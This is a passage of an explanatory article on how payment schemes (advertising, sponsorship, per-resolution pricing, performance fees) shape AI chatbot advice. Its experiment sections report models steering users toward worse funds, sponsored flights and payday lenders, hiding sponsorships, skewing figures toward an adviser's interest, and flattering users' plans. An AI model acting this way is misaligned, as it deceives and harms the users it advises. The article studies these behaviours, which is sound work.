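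Reputation offers less protection against steering. Suppose OpenAI broke its promise and let advertisers' payments affect answers, and a wrong recommendation cost the user $5,000. Under the earlier formula for an adviser on commission, OpenAI's penalty for that recommendation would be $20 if the user was a subscriber and $1 if the user was on the free plan. A $3 click would then lower the threshold for recommending the sponsored product to subscribers from a 50% chance that it is suitable to 42.5%, and OpenAI would gain by recommending it to every free user. With a $100 commission, it would gain by recommending the product to every subscriber too. OpenAI shows ads only on its free and cheapest plans, so many of the people who see them are those whose departure would cost it least. Its interest in keeping these users therefore protects them less than its promise does.

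Like the earlier estimate for a $240 plan, the calculation assumes that users blame the chatbot when it deserves blame. But some will stay because they never learn that a better choice existed. dfewer argues that a provider funded by advertising will maintain only enough quality to keep users from leaving. The argument is probably too pessimistic about qualities that users can compare immediately, such as speed or clear writing. It is more plausible for advice on pensions, where users may not discover a mistake for decades.

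Reputation protects users better when they can spot mistakes quickly and trace them to the chatbot. A programmer can often run code and see within minutes that it fails. Large businesses can test several models on the same work, and losing one such customer costs the provider far more than losing one subscriber. Users also need other providers to switch to, so reputation protects them less if a few companies come to dominate the market.

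Even a provider that worries about cancellations may not learn how to improve its advice. Most people who cancel probably don't say which answer cost them money, and they may have received it a year earlier. If the provider trains its model on ratings users give when they receive an answer, the model can keep giving advice that people like and later regret.

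## Experiments with chatbots that have a stake in the answer

If a provider earns more from one product than from another, it can instruct its chatbot to promote the first. If it earns the same either way, it has no reason to do so, and the chatbot's advice follows from its training. Most experiments on the subject measure the effect of instructing a chatbot to promote something. They show how strongly a chatbot can influence people, but not how often providers want it to.

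### Two funds that follow the same index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same invented stock index and differed only in their fees. Each fund took a fixed charge from every contribution and a percentage of the final value. The 3,700 participants included people who played advisers and banks.

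Suppose fund A charges 2% plus $1 and fund B charges 1% plus $2, which are simpler fees than the experiment's. Let x be the contribution, β the fixed charge, α the percentage and G the growth of the index, so that G is 2 if the index doubles. The client ends up with

(x − β) × (1 − α) × G.

G is the same for both funds, so the market cannot change which one is better. Fund A is better when

x < [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] ÷ (αA − αB).

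With these fees the threshold is (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01, or $100.

| Contribution and market | Fund A (2% plus $1) | Fund B (1% plus $2) |
|---|---|---|
| $50, index halves | $24.01 | $23.76 |
| $50, index unchanged | $48.02 | $47.52 |
| $50, index doubles | $96.04 | $95.04 |
| $200, index halves | $97.51 | $98.01 |
| $200, index unchanged | $195.02 | $196.02 |
| $200, index doubles | $390.04 | $392.04 |

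Someone who contributes $50 should therefore choose A and someone who contributes $200 should choose B, whatever they expect from the market and however they feel about risk. This lets the researchers score each choice as right or wrong without having to allow for luck.

In the experiment, one fund charged 9% plus 2 units of play money and the other charged 3% plus 6 units. Participants had 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much to invest before they saw the exact fees. The first fund was cheaper for investments below about 67 units, above which the second was cheaper.

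Some investors then chose a fund alone, while others first talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the chatbot to promote a randomly chosen fund but did not suggest any arguments. The chatbot appeared to one group as a neutral AI adviser and to another as a service of the investor's bank. In the second group, a participant who played the bank received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. These investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would earn it. Human advisers could earn the same bonus, and their clients had the same information about it.

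The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice it was 63.7%.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| People with no special training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers had weaker effects in both directions. Some may have been unwilling to mislead a stranger for £2.50, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they were also less persuasive when promoting the better fund. Only 200 investors talked to professionals, too few to show whether the chatbot was better than a professional at promoting the worse fund.

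The chatbot had this effect even though investors most often sent just one message. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, it gave the chatbots 6.2 out of 9 on average and the humans 4.7. A model may rate its own style of argument more highly, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results.

Financial knowledge offered limited protection against bad advice. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), people who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance. Over 87% of them chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. People who invested small amounts gained the most from good advice. Without advice, 28% of them chose correctly, compared with 74% after the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund.

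If a provider always promotes its own fund and that fund is the better choice for half of its clients, these results imply that about 61% of clients would choose correctly after talking to the neutral chatbot, slightly fewer than without any advice. The chatbot would help on balance only if the fund was better for more than about 55% of clients.

Investors were poor judges of the advice. Those the neutral chatbot steered towards the worse fund rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5, while those it steered towards the better fund rated theirs at 4.08. A provider might notice this difference across thousands of conversations, but could hardly tell from a single rating whether the advice was good.

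The experiment's main weakness is that investors had very little to lose. At the experiment's exchange rate and average growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested the full amount about six pence. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully before investing their savings.

### Models that work for a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models recommended under a gentler instruction. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, and its standing instructions encouraged it to favour three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as a similar one.

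Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking the facts in these answers would not have revealed the undisclosed sponsorship.

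The models differed most on payday loans, very expensive short-term loans. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1% of its answers, while all nine other models in this test did so at least 60% of the time. Training can evidently make a model resist a harmful sales instruction, but most of these companies' training had not done so.

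*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some were newer than those in the original study, including Qwen3.6-35B from April 2026. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

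These rates are less exact than they look. Maier, Sopa and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the flight recommendations, which gave an average of 47%. When two other models classified the same answers, the averages were 65% and 71%. The finding that many models favour sponsors still holds, but small differences between models may not.

A larger commission gives a human adviser more reason to recommend a product, but its size had much less effect on the models. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the booking site earned 20% of the ticket price instead of 1%, its rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. Wu and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested responded more consistently to the user's circumstances than to the commission. The size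 of the payment probably matters more to the provider, which decides whether to give the instruction.

Instructing GPT-4o to put the customer first reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, but in the original study GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after such an instruction.

Requests from the user worked better. Maier, Sopa and colleagues added a line to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. However, the added line also specified how to choose. This works for flights because travellers know they want a low price, but someone who needs a pension or a medical treatment may not know which criterion to use.

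### Whether disclosure protects the user

Lawmakers often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure. In the fund experiment, investors who were warned that the bank had an interest followed the chatbot about as often as those who were not. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, warned investors chose correctly only 0.8 percentage points more often. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The chatbot also appeared to come from a different provider in the bank group, so any extra trust in a bank could have offset some of the added suspicion.

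In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a more specific disclosure. They invited 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real Kindle catalogue, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B or GPT-5.2.

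| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

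Accuracy here means the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Even with labels on the books, accuracy was only 35%.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Persuasion was less effective when hidden, but still led to nearly twice the rate of sponsored choices seen under search. The five models did not differ significantly. Merely listing sponsored books first had little effect, which is mildly reassuring about providers such as OpenAI that promise to keep advertising out of the answer itself.

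The book experiment measures influence rather than harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. Some people apparently minded the persuasion once they understood it, but most still kept their book.

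Disclosure worked much better in a political experiment when it included the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to argue for the policy and conceal that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified the chatbot as AI, which was not a meaningful difference. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

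The first label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this since 2 August 2026, but that requirement alone is unlikely to protect users from a persuasive chatbot.

The quoted instructions gave people useful details, including the position the chatbot would defend, its method and its intention to hide what it was doing. The investors knew that a bank had an interest but not which fund it favoured. The readers knew which books had sponsors, but a sponsored novel can still be good. These differences may explain why only the political disclosure had a clear effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had changed many minds, and they caution that people may stop noticing a warning they see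 every day.

Even an effective warning can do harm, because it makes people doubt good advice too. Suppose a disclosure halved the neutral chatbot's influence in the fund experiment. The share of correct choices would rise from 34% to 49% among investors for whom the promoted fund was worse, but fall from 87% to 75% among those for whom it was better. If the two groups were the same size, the overall share would rise by just over one point. Disclosure is more useful if it leads people to get a second opinion, which these experiments did not allow.

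Disclosure also depends on the provider's honesty. Quoting a model's instructions would not reveal a bias that came from its training. Greubel and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on users. A firm would have to document a reason specific to the client for recommending a product if an equivalent one would leave that client better off in every state of the market. This rule would have caught the bad advice in their experiment, but few financial choices have such a clear answer.

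### Advertisements without an instruction

A model may also favour an advertiser without being asked to. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports on *Ad-verse Effects*, a study that Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. The researchers gave 33 clinical cases written by doctors to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement.

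The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, so the advertisement changed roughly one answer in eight. In four cases the rate went from zero to 100%. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

The shift was often from one medically appropriate treatment to another, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. Patients could still be worse off if the advertised drug was more expensive, but the study did not measure costs or health. It also does not show that ads in ChatGPT affect its answers, because OpenAI says it keeps the two systems separate. The result is more relevant to chatbots that read web pages before answering, since those pages may contain advertisements.

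### Models with no instruction to steer

An indifferent provider would not instruct its chatbot to promote a fund. Greubel and colleagues did not let investors talk to a chatbot without that instruction, but they tested the model without it. They gave GPT-5 mini the fees and 1,000 randomly chosen contributions, and asked it which fund was better for each. It was right 99% of the time. The bad advice in the experiment therefore came almost entirely from the instruction, and an indifferent provider could have helped most investors by leaving it out.

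However, this was an easy test of an indifferent adviser, because the model had all the facts and a precise question. A real client may not mention a debt or a plan to buy a house next year, so the adviser has to ask. Asking takes effort, and an indifferent provider has little financial reason to train its model to do it.

In the honesty tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, described earlier, the models reported the true value when the payoff had no bias and so created no conflict of interest. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K3.

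When the adviser had a bias, the models usually added it to the right figure, which would mislead a client who didn't know about it. For example, if a saver ought to move $3,000 of a $10,000 account and the adviser would like the figure to be $1,200 higher, the typical answer would be $4,200. The models weren't told to deceive. A description of the adviser's interest was enough to distort the number, and an indifferent provider would have no such interest to describe.

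*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a model that had no side to promote. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. The model's instructions contained only a description of the decision and a request to stay on topic. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

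Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that the model may have reduced donations by as much as £10. Participants nevertheless rated the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

Participants also found the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell them what they wanted to hear, and the transcripts support this. The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

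A donation has no correct amount, so the experiment can't show whether the advice was good. Agreement would do more harm to a saver who already likes an expensive fund. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that there is still very little evidence on how sycophantic AI affects people's decisions. The Indian insurance agents described earlier also went along with their customers' mistaken beliefs, but they could lose a commission by disagreeing. GPT-5.5 had nothing to sell in these conversations, so its tendency to agree more likely came from its training.

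## AI services priced by result

Some companies charge for AI by result instead of by use, a practice called outcome-based pricing. In 2023 the software company Intercom began selling Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for businesses, for 99 cents per resolved conversation. The company has since renamed itself Fin, and in June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy it for about $3.6 billion. According to Salesforce (2026), Fin has more than 30,000 business customers, and its agent resolves an average of 76% of requests.

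The price was risky at first. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that the company expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, though it later made a profit. They also cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

A provider paid by result, unlike one paid by the token, covers the cost of padding and failed answers itself. It also earns more when its product works better. If Fin handles a million conversations a month, each extra percentage point it resolves brings in another $9,900 a month.

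### What counts as a resolution

Fin still costs $0.99 per resolution. A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "That helped", and assumed if the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Fin charges for both, and counts 24 hours of silence after its last answer as leaving. It therefore charges for a customer who gives up in frustration, unless it detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a member of staff. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter rule, under which Fin charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked.

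The table combines these terms with the sales prices that Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, lists.

| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves in silence | $0.99 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Fin cancels the earlier charge |
| The customer asks for a person | None |
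| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | None |
| Fin follows a procedure that the business designed to end with a member of staff | $0.99 |
| Fin decides that a sales prospect meets the business's criteria | $9.99 |
| Fin decides that a sales prospect does not meet them | $0.99 |

The cancelled charge gives Fin's maker some reason to prevent bad answers. But the rule covers only people who return to the same conversation. If someone starts a new conversation instead and Fin resolves that one too, the business pays twice.

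The sales prices include steering pay, because Fin earns $9 more for accepting a prospect than for rejecting one. If each wrong decision cost Fin $20 in future business, then under the earlier formula for advisers on commission, Fin would gain by accepting any prospect with more than a 27.5% chance of meeting the criteria. The business writes those criteria, so it can limit the problem by making them precise.

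### Other definitions and disputes

Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge by result, but each defines the result differently (Velasco, 2026, *Pricing por resultado en IA*). Zendesk waits 72 hours to see whether the customer writes again. A language model then assesses whether the conversation resolved the request. If so, Zendesk calls it a verified resolution, and if not, a contained one. Robylon (2026), which sells competing software, says Zendesk stopped charging for contained resolutions in May 2026. In *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*, My AskAI, another competitor, puts the price at $1.50 for customers who commit in advance and $2.00 for others. SparrowDesk, a smaller seller, waits 24 hours and charges for assumed resolutions, as Fin does.

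Zendesk's check should exclude some customers who gave up. However, the language model checks only the text of the conversation, so a wrong answer that sounds right may pass. Zendesk also has a conflict of interest, because it evaluates the outcomes itself and earns money from those that pass.

Some customers have disputed what Zendesk counted as resolved. Under an earlier definition, Zendesk used AI to check that an answer was relevant, which is a lower standard than solving the problem. One business complained on a Zendesk support page that Zendesk had counted an out-of-hours message with a link to a contact form. Zendesk said in the comments on its *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* that a team was studying a change to the definition. In *How to disable Automated Resolutions Usage*, John52 (2025) objected to paying for a feature he said he had never switched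 on. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often sellers overcharge.

### Whose result the business buys

With Fin, the business pays but its customer receives the advice. Suppose a shop's customer asks whether the guarantee covers a broken $400 phone. Fin wrongly answers no, and the customer leaves the chat. The shop pays $0.99, saves perhaps $5 in staff time and avoids the $400 cost of a replacement, while the customer loses $400.

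Fin's income depends far more on the shop's result than on the customer's. It earns about 20 cents for each dollar of staff time it saves the shop. If one in five people who get a wrong answer returns to the conversation, each wrong answer costs Fin 20 cents on average. Its outcome stake is therefore 0.0005, or a twentieth of a cent for each dollar the customer loses.

The shop has its own reasons to want correct answers, because a customer wrongly refused a replacement may never buy there again, and a chatbot can promise a replacement that the guarantee does not cover. But the shop can act only on the mistakes it notices, and its bill lists mistakes as resolutions. Caruana (2026), in *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI*, notes that people contact customer service to get a problem solved, while managers usually count the calls that staff take and close. Payment per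 resolution can repeat that mistake if "resolution" is defined loosely.

### What the measure leaves out

Paying for one part of a job can make the rest of it worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using teachers as an example. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the two kinds of work compete for the same time, and teachers would do some of both without a bonus, a fixed salary can be better than paying for scores.

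Customer service has a similar problem. Suppose Fin handles 10,000 conversations a month for a shop, and each wrong answer costs the person who asked an average of $10 (both numbers are invented). The budget covers only one of two equally expensive improvements: making Fin's answers sound more reassuring, or checking them against the shop's policies.

| Improvement | Resolutions it charges for | Correct answers | Extra income for Fin | Benefit to the people asking |
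|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 8,500 | $0 | $0 |
| More reassuring wording | 7,400 | 8,500 | $396 | $0 |
| Checks against the shop's policies | 7,200 | 9,100 | $198 | $6,000 |

Fin earns twice as much from the reassuring wording. With a flat fee it would gain nothing from either improvement, so it would have no reason to refuse the checks if the shop asked for them, but also no financial reason to offer them, apart from the risk of losing the shop's business. Payment per resolution is therefore better than a flat fee when resolutions and correct answers usually go together, and worse when a provider can easily increase one without the other.

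How closely they go together depends on how many people complain. A check for mistakes increases Fin's profit only if

price × reduction in wrong answers × share of those people who would have come back > cost of the check.

Suppose the check costs two cents a conversation and reduces wrong answers by five percentage points. If one in five people who get a wrong answer come back, the check brings in one cent and Fin loses money on it. If three in five come back, it brings in three cents and is worth making.

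There is no direct evidence that pricing by result has made Fin's or Zendesk's answers less accurate. Fin also forgoes its $0.99 fee each time it detects a frustrated customer and hands the conversation over, which a company concerned only with this month's revenue would not do.

### Paying for quality that is hard to measure

A business could reduce the problem by paying for the quality of an answer, but any measure of quality is sometimes wrong, which makes an effective contract more expensive. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a buyer who wants a provider to use its best model but cannot see which model wrote the text. For example, a hospital might pay by the token for summaries of medical notes while the provider secretly sends some notes to a cheaper model.

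In the simplest case, the buyer tests each answer and pays t if it passes. The strong model passes with probability p, the weak one with a lower probability q, and the strong one costs c more to run. The provider prefers the strong model only if

t ≥ c ÷ (p − q).

Suppose the strong model costs one cent more per answer than the weak one. If the strong model passes 80% of the time and the weak model 60%, the buyer has to offer five cents per pass, or four cents per answer on average. If the weak model passes 75% of the time, the payment rises to 20 cents per pass, or 16 cents per answer on average. The buyer pays more because a pass is now weaker evidence that the provider used the strong model. Saig and the two co-authors proved a general version of this rule for several models and more than two grades. They also showed that the best contracts correspond to statistical tests of whether the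 strong model wrote the answer.

They then calculated contracts from the test results of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models. Contracts for the largest model required higher payments on easy programming problems than on harder ones, because its lead over the smaller models was narrower on the easy ones. For general conversation, GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for poor answers, a basic rate for most, and extra for the best. A buyer who knew only the upper limit of the provider's costs had to pay about 15% more on average.

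### A contract that inspects only some answers

Better measurement reduces the payments, but it also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap test and uses its result to decide whether to pay for a better one.

The main example uses 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. The cheap test is whether an answer has at least 250 characters. The better test costs $0.30 and has a person judge whether the answer beats one by GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that does is worth $2 to the buyer. In the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for each long answer and has only the short ones judged, paying $0.47 for each short answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's and nothing for those that don't.

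The published probabilities explain why this works.

| Model | Short and good | Long | Average payment | Cost to the provider | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.6% | 79% | 4.54¢ | 0.03¢ | 4.51¢ |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 90% | 4.53¢ | 0.03¢ | 4.50¢ |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 89% | 5.05¢ | 0.47¢ | 4.58¢ |

The provider uses GPT-4o, the best of the three, because it earns slightly more with that model. Without the three cents for long answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo would be the most profitable choice, because it writes short answers about twice as often as the others and so gives the provider more chances to earn the $0.47.

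GPT-4o's answers are worth $1.08 to the buyer on average, which leaves $1.00 after about five cents in payments and three cents for inspections. This is 14% more than under the nearest simpler contract, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen identify as payment by length alone. GPT-4o mini is cheaper and writes long answers just as often, so paying only for length doesn't get the provider to use GPT-4o, and the buyer gets answers worth about $0.88 instead. Inspecting every answer would leave the buyer at most $0.78, because each inspection costs $0.30.

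All three models are now obsolete, so these payments are unsuitable for current contracts. The advantage of selective inspection is more robust, as it remained when Saig and colleagues divided or multiplied the cost of inspection by five. They also recalculated the contracts 100 times with random samples of the prompts, and selective inspection did strictly better in about 90% of these runs, usually by between 1.5% and 21%.

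A larger weakness is that the analysis lets the provider choose only which AI model to run. A real provider could also tell GPT-4o to keep every answer under 250 characters. If 46% of the answers still beat GPT-4 Turbo's, as GPT-4o's short answers did, the provider would collect about 22 cents per answer instead of five. The buyer would have to inspect everything and would be left with about 40 cents. This is the multitask problem again, since a measure that helped show which AI model the provider chose becomes less useful once the provider can manipulate it.

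Sometimes the best model is not worth the payments needed to get it. In a second example, GPT-5 fixed 65% of software bugs and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. With a simple payment per fixed bug, the provider would prefer GPT-5 only if the payment was at least 19 times the difference between the two models' costs. Saig and colleagues assume that the buyer wants GPT-5 anyway, but many buyers would do better with the cheaper model.

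Buyers can also inspect at random. In theory, a buyer can make inspection almost free by checking very rarely and paying enormous sums when an answer passes, but few providers would accept such a contract. A moderate version could work for customer service. Suppose the shop has staff check 2% of Fin's resolutions at $3 each and takes back $40 for every wrong answer they find. This costs the shop six cents per resolution and raises Fin's expected loss from a wrong answer from 20 cents to about $1. The two-cent check described earlier would then be worth five cents to Fin, so Fin would make it. Saig and colleagues allow only payments to the provider, not penalties. A $40 bonus for each checked answer that is correct would create a similar incentive, but the shop could afford it only with a lower basic price.

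### The objection that models do not want money

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that payment by result can control AI agents. Human agents respond to bonuses because they want money, but an AI agent pursues whatever its designers and training have made it pursue. Designers could give it an interest in its own income, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's argument that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. One example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation.

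Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen reply that AI companies do want money. They expect the models to reflect this, either by design or because training gives them the company's goals. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the model with its provider. In the experiments with sponsored flights, the size of the commission had little effect on what models recommended, which supports Kolt on the narrower point.

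Pricing by result can work, however, as long as the provider responds to the incentive. The provider decides which model to run, how many checks to make and when to involve a person. It can also pay for a more capable model. Fin now uses its own model, Apex, which Salesforce says resolves more requests than the leading general-purpose models. Pricing may not be the reason, since other providers also train specialised models, but a company paid per resolution has an obvious motive to do so.

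A provider can do less about questions nobody anticipated, and here Fin's pricing may make Kolt's problem worse. Suppose Fin has a 40% chance of answering such a question correctly, and one in five people who get a wrong answer comes back. Fin then earns 87 cents on average by guessing, and nothing by giving no answer and passing the question to staff. A business can correct this by writing a procedure that ends with a handoff to staff, for which Fin also earns $0.99, but it has to foresee the situation to do so.

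## A share of the client's result

A business that pays per resolution is paying for a proxy for a good answer. An adviser who instead takes a percentage of the client's gains has a real stake in the outcome. Whether this improves the advice depends largely on whether the adviser also pays part of the client's losses.

### Gains without losses

Suppose an adviser takes 20% of any gain and bears none of the losses. The client can choose between a safe gain of $500 and a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $3,000. The safe option pays the adviser $100. The gamble pays the adviser $600 half the time, or $300 on average, although the client's average gain is zero even before the fee.

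| Adviser's share | Adviser's income, safe gain | Adviser's average income, gamble | Client's result after the fee, safe gain | Client's average result after the fee, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of gains only | $100 | $300 | $400 | −$300 |
| 20% of gains and losses | $100 | $0 | $400 | $0 |

Lowering the adviser's percentage doesn't remove the incentive to recommend the gamble. At 5%, the adviser would earn $25 from the safe gain and an average of $75 from the gamble, which is still three times as much. Because the adviser shares in the client's gains but not the losses, the adviser earns more on average when the client's results vary more widely.

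Hedge funds typically charge this way, taking 5% to 25% of the year's return on top of a fixed fee, as Elton, Gruber and Blake (2002) explain in a draft of *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*. These funds also use a high-water mark, so after a loss the manager earns no share until the client has recovered it. In the example, a $3,000 loss would cost the adviser $600 in later fees, but only if the client stays and the investments recover.

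Sharing the client's losses removes an adviser's reason to gamble but can make the adviser too cautious. Suppose the risky option has an even chance of gaining $5,000 or losing $3,000, making it worth $1,000 to the client on average. An adviser with a 20% share of gains and losses would earn $200 on average, but would owe $600 half the time. Many human advisers would prefer a guaranteed $100.

A chatbot provider could spread this risk over a million clients. If the clients' results were independent, it would earn close to $200 million. But if the chatbot sent them all into the same fund, the provider would either earn $1 billion or owe $600 million. Few companies would sign such a contract without a limit on their losses, and any limit would partly restore the one-sided share.

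### What American law allows

Section 205 of the US Investment Advisers Act (*Investment advisory contracts* in the U.S. Code) has restricted performance fees since 1940. An adviser who must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally may not take a share of the gains on a client's funds. The adviser may charge a percentage of the client's total assets, such as the common 1% annual fee.

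The SEC may exempt clients who do not need this protection, for reasons such as wealth or financial experience. Since 29 June 2026, an adviser has been able to charge a performance fee if the client has at least $1.4 million under the adviser's management or a net worth above $2.7 million (Federal Register, 2026). The SEC raised these thresholds from $1.1 million and $2.2 million only to adjust for inflation. A chatbot provider that had to register as an adviser could therefore not charge someone with $10,000 in savings 20% of their gains. The $3,000 gamble is just as bad a deal for a millionaire who doesn't recognise it, even though the exemption is based on the assumption that wealthy clients can look after themselves.

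Since 1970 the law has allowed mutual funds to charge for performance only if the fee rises and falls in proportion to the fund's results compared with a suitable index. The same exception covers other contracts for investments of more than $1 million. In practice, a small saver can share losses with an investment manager only through a fund.

Elton and colleagues give an example of such a fee. A fund charges 1% of assets, plus or minus a tenth of the difference between its return and the index's, with that difference capped at four percentage points. On $10,000, the fee is $100 if the fund matches the index, $140 if it is four or more points ahead, and $60 if it is four or more points behind.

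The limits explain how even a two-sided fee can encourage gambling. Suppose the fund is six points behind the index and the manager will earn $60 if nothing changes. If the manager takes a risk with an even chance of gaining or losing six points against the index, the fund ends up either level, with a fee of $100, or twelve points behind, with a fee of $60. The average fee rises to $80.

### Funds whose fees fall as well as rise

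In the published version of their article, Elton and colleagues (2003) found that funds with these fees were a good deal for investors but took more risk. Their sample grew from 40 funds in 1990 to 108 in 1999, when those funds held 10.5% of the money in American stock and bond funds. They matched each fund with four similar funds that had no such fee.

According to the 2002 draft, the funds with performance fees earned about one percentage point a year more than the others after adjusting for risk. Just over half of this advantage came from choosing better investments and the rest from lower charges. If these funds had charged as much as their competitors, they would have done only slightly better than a mix of indexes with the same risk, and the difference would not have been statistically significant.

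The performance part of the fee barely changed the managers' pay, lowering it by an average of 0.006% of assets a year. One reason is that the funds moved about 5% less than their benchmarks, on average, in a decade when the benchmarks rose. Some individual funds still had large adjustments. The five biggest bonuses ranged from $11 million to $58 million, and the five biggest penalties from $17 million to $120 million.

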